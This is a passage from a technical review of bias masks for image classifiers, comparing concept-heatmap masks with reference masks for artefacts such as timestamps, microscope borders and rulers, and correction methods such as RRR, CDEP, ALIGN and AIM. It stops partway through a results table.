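The size of a mask limits its IoU, as Qiu (2026) points out for boxes in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*. If a box is larger than the reference, with ρ times its area, its IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ wherever it is placed. Boxes made with class activation mapping, a standard heatmap method, had a median of 5.92 times the reference area, and a box of that size could score at most 0.17. Similarly, a mask with a tenth of the reference area cannot score above 0.1.

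Some studies use a more lenient score, the *hit rate*, which is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the reference mask. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows how far the hit rate can diverge from IoU. In one radiograph, a heatmap of fluid around the lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but counted as a hit. In another, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682 but counted as a miss, because the point chosen as most representative lay outside the reference mask.

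A low IoU can also come from a bad threshold on a good heatmap. Kuroki and Yamasaki separate the effect of the threshold from the quality of the heatmap by keeping the top n% of pixels, computing the IoU for many values of n, and taking the area under the resulting curve. This works well for comparing heatmap methods, but someone who needs one finished mask still needs the IoU at the threshold they will use.

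### The timestamp and the microscope border

Drawing reference masks by hand takes time, while inserting an artefact gives an exact mask for every image with little extra work. But an inserted artefact is likely to be easy to locate, since it looks much the same every time and no other features naturally occur with it.

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues used inserted artefacts for their only numerical test of computed masks. They added a microscope-like border to 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and a timestamp to 10% of the disease images in HyperKvasir. HyperKvasir contains 10,662 endoscopy images in 23 categories, which they had merged into "disease" and "no disease". They then trained VGG16 and ResNet50 networks on each dataset.

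For each network, they fitted CAVs at four layers, computed concept heatmaps with LRP and measured artefact relevance. They then converted the heatmaps to binary masks with Otsu's method and measured the masks' IoU with the reference masks.

| Network and layer | Timestamp: artefact relevance | Timestamp: IoU | Microscope: artefact relevance | Microscope: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Conv 4 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
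| VGG16, Conv 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, Conv 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, Conv 13 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, Block 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, Block 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, Block 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, Block 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The timestamp masks are fairly good at most layers. An IoU of 0.68 is better than it may sound, because two masks of equal size with that score each cover 81% of the other. At 0.60 each covers 75% of the other, and at 0.26 each covers 41%.

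In VGG16, the IoU for the timestamp is higher than the artefact relevance at every layer, so thresholding removed a lot of faint relevance elsewhere in the image. The share of a mask's pixels that are correct can't be lower than its IoU, so at Conv 7, on average, at least 58% of the marked pixels lay on the timestamp. Only 38% of the relevance did, so a binary mask is cleaner than a soft one for this artefact and network.

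The IoU of the microscope masks never exceeds 0.16, although around half of the relevance falls inside the reference mask at most layers. The IoU is low because the reference covers the whole dark area, while the networks respond to the circle's edge.

### Correct pixels with a low score

An illustration with invented dimensions shows how severe this effect is. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, in which everything outside a circle of radius 100 is black. The image has 50,176 pixels and the circle covers about 31,416, which leaves a reference mask of 18,760. Suppose the computed mask is a ring 4 pixels wide, just outside the circle. Its area is

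π(104² − 100²) ≈ 2,564

All these pixels are correct, so artefact relevance is 1. But the IoU is only 2,564 / 18,760 ≈ 0.14, because the ring leaves out the rest of the dark area.

A real heatmap of an edge will probably cover both sides of it. If the ring is 10 pixels wide and centred on the edge, about 3,220 of its pixels lie in the dark area and 3,063 inside the circle. If relevance is spread evenly over the ring, artefact relevance is 0.51 and the IoU is 0.15. These are close to the best results for the microscope, which are 0.50 and 0.14 in VGG16, and 0.55 and 0.16 in ResNet50. The actual border may have had other dimensions, but a mask of the edge would explain both scores.

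Whether such a mask is wrong depends on what it is supposed to show. Pahde and colleagues list the result as a limitation of locating features with heatmaps, though the mask may still describe the network accurately. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference for an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, while heatmaps typically highlight the parts of its edge that best distinguish it from a normal one.

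Wienholt and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which the worse explanation scores higher on overlap with a human outline. Suppose that every radiograph with a fracture carries the letter "R", every radiograph without one carries "L", and a network relies entirely on the letters. One heatmap method correctly highlights the letters, while another highlights random bones. If researchers score both against outlines of the fractures, the random method scores higher because it occasionally hits a fracture by chance.

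Qiu found a real case of this conflict. The PACE method multiplies a classifier's heatmap by a map of how unusual each part of the radiograph is. The second map comes from a separate network that was never trained on diagnoses. PACE overlapped more with radiologists' boxes than two standard heatmap methods did, but it was the worst of the three at identifying the regions that changed the classifier's output when Qiu covered them. A higher IoU therefore doesn't show that a mask better records what the network uses.

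The low IoU for the microscope border doesn't prove the opposite either. A concept heatmap starts from a ∘ h, so a position with no activity gets no relevance. A uniformly black area contains no edges or texture and may activate few channels. If a network recognised the border partly by the lack of activity around it, the heatmap could not show this. Researchers could test this more directly by editing the images in two ways, replacing all but a thin dark ring of the black area with skin in one version and blurring the edge of the intact border in another, to see which change lowers the bias score more.

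The ring does not help remove the border, because painting skin over the ring would leave most of the black area in place and create a new edge a few pixels further out. Testing whether the ring works as a training signal requires training a model with it.

### Comparing with a trivial mask

Neither score means much without a baseline. A heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly over the image has an artefact relevance equal to the share of the image that the artefact covers. In the illustration, the black area covers 37% of the image, so an artefact relevance of 0.50 is only modestly above this baseline. For a timestamp covering 2% of the image, 0.50 would be 25 times the baseline. The microscope and timestamp columns of the table are therefore not directly comparable.

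IoU has the same problem. A mask that marks every pixel of the illustrated image would be useless for almost any purpose, yet it would score 0.37 against the black area, more than twice the best score for the microscope border.

A finding's predictable position can also inflate a score. Qiu compared the boxes from heatmaps with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or fixed at the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, the best of these controls succeeded every time at a lenient threshold, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Across the other findings, the standard heatmap methods often did no better than the controls. They beat the best control on two to four of seven findings in one dataset and on two of eight in another. Qiu reports that three radiologists beat it on four to seven.

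A simple edge detector can be hard to beat. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heatmaps from a detector of AI-edited images against the locations of the edits. The best heatmap method that returned a map for all 200 test images had a hit rate of 0.605, compared with 0.650 for a plain edge map and 0.560 for the centre of the image. The paper attributes this result to the dataset, not to the methods.

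Pahde and colleagues report no such baselines. An edge detector might do about as well as the networks on the microscope border, since the border's outline is one of the strongest edges in the image. If the border always has the same size and position, a single mask would score 1 on every image. A useful control for the timestamp would be to score each computed mask against the reference mask from a different image. If the score barely changed, most of it would be due to the timestamp's usual position.

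### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer can more than double the IoU, and the best layer depends on the artefact. Middle layers work best for the timestamp, with IoUs of 0.60 at Conv 10 of VGG16 and 0.68 at block 2 of ResNet50. The earliest layers tested work best for the microscope border, where the IoU falls with depth, from 0.16 to 0.04 in ResNet50.

The best layer for finding images with an artefact may be the worst for locating the artefact within them. For the timestamp, the table compares the average precision of the image ranking described earlier with the two localisation scores.

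| Network and layer | Average precision | Artefact relevance | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Conv 4 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| VGG16, Conv 7 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| VGG16, Conv 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| VGG16, Conv 13 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50, Block 1 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50, Block 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ResNet50, Block 3 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| ResNet50, Block 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

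In VGG16, Conv 4 gives the best ranking but by far the worst masks. The masks from Conv 13, which gives the worst ranking, have twice the IoU.

Pooling may be part of the reason, because a few distinctive strokes in the timestamp can decide the pooled score used for the ranking, while the heatmap covers every position. Early channels respond to simple patterns such as edges, which also occur in tissue folds and reflections, so relevance may be spread across the image.

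In ResNet50, the two localisation scores peak at different layers, IoU at block 2 and artefact relevance at block 3. The difference in IoU is small, 0.68 against 0.65, and could be due to chance, since Pahde and colleagues give one figure per layer without a measure of uncertainty. If the difference is real, block 3 concentrates more relevance on the timestamp, but its thresholded mask matches the timestamp's shape slightly less well. Block 3 would then be the better source of soft masks and block 2 of binary ones.

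Someone masking a real artefact usually has no reference masks for choosing a layer. They could outline the artefact in a few dozen images, or insert a realistic copy into clean images, and see which layer locates it best. Choosing a layer by its probe's accuracy is risky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that probes in later layers tend to be more accurate but may represent the concept less well. They measured their probes' localisation at only one layer, so their results don't show how accuracy and localisation are related across layers.

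### Scores for everyday objects

Timestamps are an easy target because researchers can insert them independently of anything else in the picture. The localisation results for everyday objects by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give some idea of what happens when a concept has natural companions. Their *segmentation score* is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the object, averaged over N images:

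S = (1/N) Σ (m · φ⁺) / Σ φ⁺

Here φ⁺ is the concept map with negative values set to zero, and m is the object's outline at the resolution of the layer's grid. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions. Because each map is divided by its own total, an image with a very high concept score counts no more than any other.

The calculation is much like the one for artefact relevance, but uses the layer's grid instead of the pixels. Some of these scores appeared earlier as "positive contributions on the object". The full set follows, averaged over 148 kinds of object and five repetitions.

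| Probe | Separate weights for each position | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Pattern-CAV | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Trained on outlines | 23.1% | 22.5% |
| Average of ordinary and outline-trained | 19.3% | 20.5% |
| Trained on labels and outlines together | 14.7% | 15.2% |

Pooling improved every type of probe except those trained on outlines, whose score dropped slightly, by about as much as the scores vary between repetitions. Combining both kinds of training in one loss did worse than ordinary training. The researchers found this combination hard to optimise reliably, and they had given the outlines a weight of only 1%.

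These scores also need a baseline. The objects had to cover at least 1% of an image, but many would cover far more. If they covered 15% on average, a map spread evenly over the image would score 15%, and the ordinary probe would be hardly better. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do not report the average coverage. The comparison between probes is still fair, because they are all scored on the same objects.

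The best probe here scores 23%, compared with 74% for the timestamp in the same kind of network. The experiments differ in several ways, including the layer, the method of making the map and the number of training images, so the gap has no single explanation. But objects such as cars and horses appear alongside roads and meadows, which the probes partly learned. Real artefacts may also appear alongside other features, so the timestamp results are probably optimistic.

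### Real artefacts outlined by people

Pahde and colleagues show only examples of computed masks of plasters, rulers, pacemakers and endoscope insertion tubes. Scoring the masks would require outlines drawn by people, and a large set of such outlines now exists for skin images.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, searched the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019 for artefacts and published masks for 9,187 images with vignetting (dark corners or borders), 3,445 with rulers and 621 with ink. They also made masks of hair. They used a different procedure for each type:

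- **Ink.** Annotators laid a semi-transparent black layer over the photograph and traced the marks with a brush.
- **Vignetting.** Annotators placed a black circle on a white layer and adjusted it until it enclosed all of the unaffected skin. Everything outside the circle became the mask.
- **Hair and rulers.** A segmentation network, ChimeraNet, produced the masks, and annotators corrected them where necessary.

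The annotators met regularly to agree on questions such as where a shadow ends. Two reviewers then checked all the vignetting masks, and three checked the ink masks. They worked with senior investigators to settle disagreements.

These masks would have several limitations as references. The annotations don't include plasters. Hair and ruler masks share one file type, so computing an IoU for rulers alone might require separating them first. The vignetting masks cover the whole dark area, like the reference for the inserted microscope border, so a network that responds to the edge of a real border would again get a low IoU.

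The hair and ruler masks also come partly from ChimeraNet, a network whose masks are imperfect. In an earlier test on HAM10000, one of the collections that make up ISIC 2019, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly but had an IoU of only 0.65. The two figures differ so much because hair covers little of the image. If hair covered 3%, an empty mask would be right for 97% of pixels. Thin structures are hard even for a network trained to outline them, so a concept mask with an IoU of 0.5 for hair or rulers might be a good result.

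Knowing how well two people's masks agree would help in interpreting such a score, but Wegley and colleagues give no figure. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) measured agreement on a small subsample of 6,000 real and synthetic images, but the annotators recorded only which artefacts each image contained, not where they were.

A study of chest radiographs comes closer to a complete test. Saporta and colleagues asked two radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding, including support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well a person would score. The researchers made heatmaps with seven methods and thresholded them with Otsu's method.

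Grad-CAM, generally the best of the seven, had a mean IoU of 0.163 for support devices and a hit rate of 0.357. This was among the worst results for any finding, even though the network was very good at recognising when a device was present. A different thresholding scheme gave similar overall results. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image. Many wires and tubes have all three properties.

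Wienholt and colleagues tested other networks on the same outlines. Their own network, MedicalPatchNet, divides a radiograph into square patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results, so its map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The table gives the hit rates for support devices.

| Source of the brightest point | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.933 |
| MedicalPatchNet | 0.668 |
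| MedicalPatchNet, scaled by the predicted probability | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.272 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.225 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.130 |

Radiologists agree closely on where the devices are, so vague outlines cannot explain the heatmaps' low scores. *SHAMSUL* (2023) also reports low scores for support devices, though only on single example images. Heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME all had IoUs of 0.01 or less in these examples.

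The choice of images also affects an average IoU. Saporta and colleagues counted only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding. When Wienholt and colleagues did the same across all ten findings, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.238 and the scaled version of MedicalPatchNet 0.168. They then included false alarms and missed findings, which count as zero because one of the two masks is empty. Grad-CAM++ fell to 0.054 and MedicalPatchNet to 0.069, which reversed their order. Researchers evaluating bias masks similarly have to decide whether to include images wrongly labelled as containing the artefact.

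None of these chest results measures a concept mask made with a CAV. The heatmaps explain the network's output for "support devices", which it was trained to recognise, and most come from coarser methods than LRP. But they show how computed maps perform on real objects that often act as spurious features. In one radiograph that the networks wrongly diagnosed with a collapsed lung, all four heatmap methods that Wienholt and colleagues compared highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition.

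No study appears to have scored CAV-based masks against human outlines of real artefacts, although the necessary material is available, at least for ink, rulers and pacemakers. The best direct evidence of how accurate such masks can be is therefore the IoUs of 0.60 and 0.68 for an inserted timestamp, which is a favourable case.

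## Training a model to ignore the masked region

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) uses a bias mask to add a penalty to the training loss. Researchers usually apply it to a classifier that already relies on the artefact and train it further with

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ (m · g)²

Here m is the mask and g is the input gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the log of the predicted probability. The sum runs over all pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One training step works as follows:

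1. The network classifies the image, which gives the classification loss.
2. Backpropagation continues all the way to the pixels and gives the gradient g.
3. Multiplying g by the mask removes every gradient outside the artefact. The remaining gradients are squared and added up.
4. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the classification loss plus λ times this sum.

The last step takes more computation than ordinary training because it involves calculating how the weights affect a gradient. If an image has no artefact, its mask is zero everywhere and only the classification loss remains. RRR doesn't change the images, and the trained classifier doesn't need masks to make predictions.

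### The effect of λ

Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, one for a dark lesion and one for a ruler. In the training images, both are 1 for every melanoma and 0 otherwise. The score is w₁ · lesion + w₂ · ruler, and it should be 1 for melanoma. Any two weights that add to 1 fit these images perfectly, and ordinary training might settle on 0.5 for each. A benign lesion without the dark feature would then score 0.5 if it were next to a ruler.

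The gradient with respect to the ruler is w₂, so an exact mask of the ruler adds a penalty of λw₂². The classifier can avoid this penalty and still fit the images by moving all the weight to the lesion, so any positive λ works in this example.

Now suppose the mask is soft and also gives the lesion a value of 0.5. The penalty becomes λ(0.25w₁² + w₂²). If the classification loss is the squared error on the melanoma images, the best weights are 4/(5 + λ) for the lesion and 1/(5 + λ) for the ruler.

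| λ | Lesion weight | Ruler weight | Score for melanoma with a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The ruler's share of the total weight falls from a half to a fifth, so even this poor mask helps. But the share is a fifth for every λ, and raising λ only makes the classifier less sensitive to both inputs. Pahde and colleagues call this over-correction and warn that it can damage legitimate features, while a very small λ may have no effect. In a real network, over-correction can happen even with an exact mask, because the same filters may respond to the edge of a ruler and the edge of a lesion.

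Researchers choose λ by comparing results for many values on validation images. In their 2025 experiments, Pahde and colleagues tried values from 10 to 5 billion and settled on ones between 1,000 and 500,000 for VGG16 and ResNet50. The validation set should include images in which the artefact appears with the wrong class. If the artefact predicts the label as well in the validation set as in the training data, ignoring it won't improve a classifier's validation results, and the comparison will favour a λ that is too small.

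The penalty also depends on the classifier's confidence, which may be one reason λ has to be so large. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The penalty, which squares this gradient, is 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even if the score depends on the ruler just as much.

### A cosine version and CDEP

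In their 2023 framework, Pahde and colleagues replaced the squared gradient with a cosine similarity:

penalty = (|g| · m) / (‖g‖ ‖m‖)

The researchers replaced the squared penalty with the cosine because gradients vary a lot in deep networks, which can make training unstable. Suppose the gradient is 3 at a pixel outside the mask and 4 at a pixel inside it. The squared penalty is 16 and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. If the network halves both gradients, the squared penalty falls to 4 but the cosine stays at 0.8. To lower the cosine, the network has to become less sensitive to the artefact relative to the rest of the image. The researchers also took the gradient of the predicted class's score before its conversion to a probability, so the penalty does not fade as the classifier becomes confident. They chose values of λ from 100 to 5,000.

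Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP), which Rieger and colleagues introduced, does not use gradients to measure importance. During the forward pass, it splits each layer's output into a part that comes from the masked pixels and a part that comes from the others. At the end, each part has an importance score, β_in for the masked pixels and β_out for the rest, and

penalty = e^β_in / (e^β_in + e^β_out)

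With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.73. If training lowers the artefact's score to 0, the penalty falls to 0.27.

The two approaches can disagree because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a ruler fades into an image, and the network's score jumps when the ruler is half visible and then stays level. In an ordinary photograph the ruler is fully visible, so the gradient is close to zero, yet removing the ruler would change the prediction. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) calls gradients ineffective explanations for highly non-linear models because the gradients are not robust to perturbations of the spurious features. CDEP scores the whole region at once, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem, but it needs a rule for splitting the output of every type of layer, and Pahde and colleagues could not apply the existing implementations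 to EfficientNet.

### Computed masks against reference masks

Pahde and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether computed masks are good enough for training. They used RRR to correct networks that had learned to use the inserted microscope border or timestamp, and compared three kinds of mask: concept heatmaps as soft masks, the same heatmaps thresholded with Otsu's method, and the exact reference masks. They measured accuracy on clean images and on a biased test set, in which images of every class had the artefact. Before correction, VGG16 labelled 88% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma when the border was present.

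| Network and masks | Border: clean | Border: biased | Timestamp: clean | Timestamp: biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no correction | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| VGG16, heatmaps | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| VGG16, Otsu masks | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| VGG16, reference masks | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50, no correction | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50, heatmaps | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
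| ResNet50, Otsu masks | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| ResNet50, reference masks | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

In VGG16, the Otsu masks did almost as well as the reference masks for the timestamp and just as well for the border, even though the IoU of the computed border masks was at most 0.14. In ResNet50, the Otsu masks achieved only 65% of the reference masks' improvement for the border and 70% for the timestamp.

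The gradient penalty, rather than less accurate masks, seems to be the main reason ResNet50 benefited less than VGG16. The best timestamp masks from ResNet50 had a higher IoU than those from VGG16 (0.68 against 0.60), and even exact masks left ResNet50's accuracy on the biased images far below its accuracy on the clean ones. The network was able to do better, since a correction through the CAV, without any mask, raised its accuracy on the biased images to 0.76 for the border and 0.96 for the timestamp. Under the gradient penalty, the network may have made its response to the artefact locally flat while still relying on the artefact, as in the example of the fading ruler. Its heatmaps fit this explanation, since the relevance on the border barely changed.

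The experiment with static noise in electrocardiograms also suggests that exact masks are not always enough. The mask marked the one second of each recording that contained the noise. The noise caused false diagnoses of the associated heart condition at a rate of 43% without correction, 32% with RRR, and between 2% and 9% with the methods that used a CAV.

Tuning λ separately for each kind of mask may have hidden some of the computed masks' faults. A mask that misses part of the artefact gives a smaller penalty, and a larger λ can make up for that. The chosen λ was five times larger with computed masks than with reference masks for the timestamp in VGG16 (5,000 versus 1,000) and the border in ResNet50 (500,000 versus 100,000). In the other two cases, it was no larger. Tuning separately is a fair way to compare the masks, since anyone using them would tune λ too, but it doesn't show how they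 would perform with the same λ.

The table has one figure for each setting and no measure of how much the results vary between training runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. It also lacks a control with deliberately wrong masks. Penalising gradients in random regions would make a network smoother in general, which might account for part of the improvement.

### Which mask errors matter

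A mask with a low IoU can still contain most of the pixels that matter to the penalty. In the earlier illustration, a ring of 2,564 pixels covered 14% of a dark area of 18,760 pixels. If the gradient is five times as large on the ring as in the rest of the dark area, its square is 25 times as large. The ring then accounts for

25 · 2,564 / (25 · 2,564 + 16,196) ≈ 80%

of the penalty that the full reference mask would give. A convolutional network also applies the same filters at every position, so a change that weakens its response at the ring will weaken it elsewhere too.

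The reference mask may even be the less suitable of the two. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that accurate annotations do not necessarily match the evidence a network uses. If the network does not use the interior of the dark area, penalizing it there would add little, except to discourage the network from using that area later.

Extra pixels in the masks did little measurable harm in these experiments. About half of the relevance in the border heatmaps lay outside the reference mask, yet training with heatmaps gave about the same clean accuracy as training with reference masks in VGG16, and higher clean accuracy in ResNet50. But the extra pixels around a circular border probably show skin near the circle's edge, not the lesion in the centre. The experiments do not test masks that cover part of the lesion, as masks of a plaster might.

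The same concern applies to bounding boxes, which are quicker to draw than outlines. A box fits a horizontal timestamp almost perfectly but fits a diagonal ruler very badly. A 200-by-20-pixel ruler at 45 degrees covers 4,000 pixels, but the smallest upright box around it covers about 24,200. That box fills nearly half of a 224-by-224 image and could easily include the lesion.

Researchers can test tolerance to mask errors by damaging good masks on purpose, but the result depends on the type of damage. One test in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds random noise to the maps that guide training. Computed masks have more systematic errors, such as missing the interior of a border or including the lesion in every image. These errors don't cancel out over thousands of training images the way random ones might.

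Some methods compare the mask with a heatmap instead of a raw gradient, so errors in the heatmap matter too. When the same paper replaced Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of an image, accuracy on image collections that differed from the training data rose from 38.2% to 40.5%, from 39.0% to 44.5% and from 46.6% to 50.2%. For such methods, a less noisy heatmap may help as much as a better mask.

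### Earlier results, and several artefacts in one model

In 2023, Pahde and colleagues tested RRR and CDEP on real plasters and on text inserted into 10% of the melanoma images with random size, position and rotation. They used the cosine version of RRR and trained only the last fully connected layers, for ten epochs. For the biased test set, they inserted the text into every image, or pasted in plasters. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the biased test images, then on the original ones.

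| Artefact and network | No correction | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster, VGG16 | 71.5 / 80.1 | 74.4 / 78.0 | 72.3 / 80.2 |
| Plaster, ResNet-18 | 76.8 / 83.3 | 77.1 / 83.4 | 77.5 / 81.5 |
| Plaster, EfficientNet-B0 | 80.1 / 85.4 | 80.1 / 84.6 | Not tested |
| Text, VGG16 | 19.1 / 86.9 | 32.4 / 85.4 | 18.9 / 86.9 |
| Text, ResNet-18 | 35.6 / 89.5 | 75.7 / 84.8 | 59.4 / 87.9 |
| Text, EfficientNet-B0 | 30.2 / 90.8 | 65.9 / 89.8 | Not tested |

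The gains for plasters were small because pasted plasters did much less damage than the text, which left less to correct. Some of that damage may have come from plasters that covered part of the lesion, and no correction can recover the hidden part.

VGG16's accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%. The real plasters in these images appear only beside ordinary moles, so a classifier that stops using them loses a cue that helps on this test set, and the drop is not necessarily a sign of over-correction.

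For the text, RRR worked much better in ResNet-18 than in VGG16, the opposite of what the 2025 results for VGG16 and ResNet50 might suggest. The researchers suggest that the text signal was too strong in VGG16, and that training only the last layer did not let the network learn another way to reach the diagnosis. The success of RRR therefore depends on more than the network family. In the radiographs of children's hands, the same kind of text was easier to correct in VGG16, where RRR raised biased accuracy from 13.6% to 58.5%. For the lead letter "L", it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 65.7%.

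A classifier that loses one shortcut may start to use another, and one that is corrected for a second artefact may relearn the first. To prevent relearning, Pahde and colleagues kept the earlier penalties when they corrected VGG16 for skin markers, plasters and rulers in turn. By the third round, the loss was

classification loss + λ₁ · marker penalty + λ₂ · plaster penalty + λ₃ · ruler penalty

The table gives the accuracy after each round, in percent. The middle columns are for test images with the named artefact pasted in.

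| Corrected so far | Skin markers | Plasters | Rulers | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
| Markers | 72.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Markers and plasters | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 79.7 |
| All three | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 79.9 |

Correcting for plasters and correcting for rulers each raised accuracy by two to three points on images with that artefact, and later rounds did not undo the gains. Correcting for skin markers did little for images with markers but helped slightly with plasters. The researchers suggest that the network represents these artefacts with overlapping features. They found no new shortcuts, but warn that retraining larger parts of the network might introduce some.

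This approach needs a set of masks and a value of λ for every artefact. It also corrects only what someone has already found.

### Marking the object instead

Core Risk Minimization uses masks of the object itself and discourages reliance on everything else. It therefore does not need a list of spurious features. Singla and colleagues add random noise outside the object during training:

x* = x + z ∘ (1 − c)

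Here x is the image, z is the noise and c is the core mask, which is one on the object and zero elsewhere. The classifier must classify x* correctly. Where a soft mask has a value of 0.5, the pixel receives noise at half strength. If an image has no mask, setting c to one everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gives ordinary training.

The method is not meant to eliminate context in every case. When a bright flame completely hides a matchstick, for example, the flame is the best evidence that the matchstick is there. The strength of the noise controls how much the classifier can still learn from the surroundings.

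The networks overfitted to the noise and classified clean images less accurately, so the researchers left the noise out of randomly selected batches. They also added an RRR penalty outside the core mask, Σ((1 − c) · g)². The table shows results for a ResNet-50, in percent, averaged over four training runs.

| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
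| Ordinary | 74.37 | 52.02 | 12.12 |
| Random noise | 73.74 | 59.23 | 11.49 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06 | 54.37 | 12.37 |
| Both | 74.95 | 63.86 | 8.97 |

The combination raised accuracy on images with noisy surroundings by almost 12 points without lowering accuracy on clean images. The test adds the same kind of noise as the training, but if the network had only become more tolerant of noise, accuracy should also have risen with noise on the object, and it fell. The network may still have learned to treat noisy regions as irrelevant, which would not help with a real change of background. The gradient penalty alone involves no noise, but its gain of 2.35 points is not much larger than the variation between runs.

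The masks were rough because they came from the 7 by 7 grids of single neurons, and Singla and colleagues used the maps of all core neurons for every training image, even when a neuron was barely active. The results therefore suggest that object masks can also be quite inaccurate and still be useful. But while the network can keep using any part of a plaster that a bias mask misses, training discourages it from using any part of a bird that a core mask misses.

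### Learning the masks during training

All of these methods fix the masks before training begins. ALIGN, the method in *From Attribution to Action*, trains a second network, the masker, to produce a soft mask M of the regions that support the correct class. The masker tries to maximise

p(x ∘ M) − p(x ∘ (1 − M))

where p is the classifier's probability for the correct class. If the kept region gives a probability of 0.9 and the rest gives 0.2, the difference is 0.7. Two further terms encourage small masks and smooth outlines. The classifier trains alone for 200 iterations, then the two networks take turns. The classifier's loss includes a term that pulls its Grad-CAM heatmap towards the current mask.

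To test whether the learned masks helped, the researchers either replaced them with masks from SAM or the brightness of each pixel, or removed the term that uses the mask. The table gives the percentage accuracy on four collections of everyday photographs.

| Masks used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
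| Brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

The accuracies in the table mostly contradict the paper's conclusion that SAM's masks and the brightness masks both improve on training without masks. SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than no masks on all four collections, and lower accuracy than the brightness masks, which contain no information about where the object is. The learned masks were best on three collections, but on VOC2007 their lead over the brightness masks was only 0.01 points, so the gain there may have little to do with finding the object.

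Segmentation models may still be suitable despite SAM's poor results, because the researchers used SAM without adapting it to the task. Its masks were sometimes fragmented, almost empty or mainly of the background. Four volunteers compared the two kinds of mask and chose the learned ones 149 times and SAM's 115 times, a fairly modest advantage for the learned masks.

ALIGN also beat ordinary training in eight of twelve combinations where the test images came from a different collection than the training images. It did worst against ordinary training when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, where its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary training.

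Learning the mask this way could backfire when an artefact is strong. The masker is trained to find pixels that let the classifier recognise the correct class, and nothing in the loss distinguishes a plaster from a lesion. If the classifier relies on plasters to recognise benign moles, a mask of the plaster will score well, and the next step will train the classifier to rely on the plaster even more.

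*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) builds the masks into the classifier. Small added networks select which positions to keep in the feature grids of several layers, and set the activations at all other positions to zero. The classifier predicts from the remaining activations. Class labels are the only supervision, and an optional penalty gradually shrinks the kept area to a target such as 25% or 35%.

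The table gives results for a ConvNeXt-tiny network with masks at its last two stages. Each cell shows accuracy followed by the share of the heatmap that falls on the object, both in percent. For Waterbirds, the table reports accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. In the 100% version, the background matches the bird in every training image. TravelingBirds also has backgrounds that predict the class in training but not in testing.

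| Dataset | Ordinary | AIM, 25% kept | AIM, 35% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
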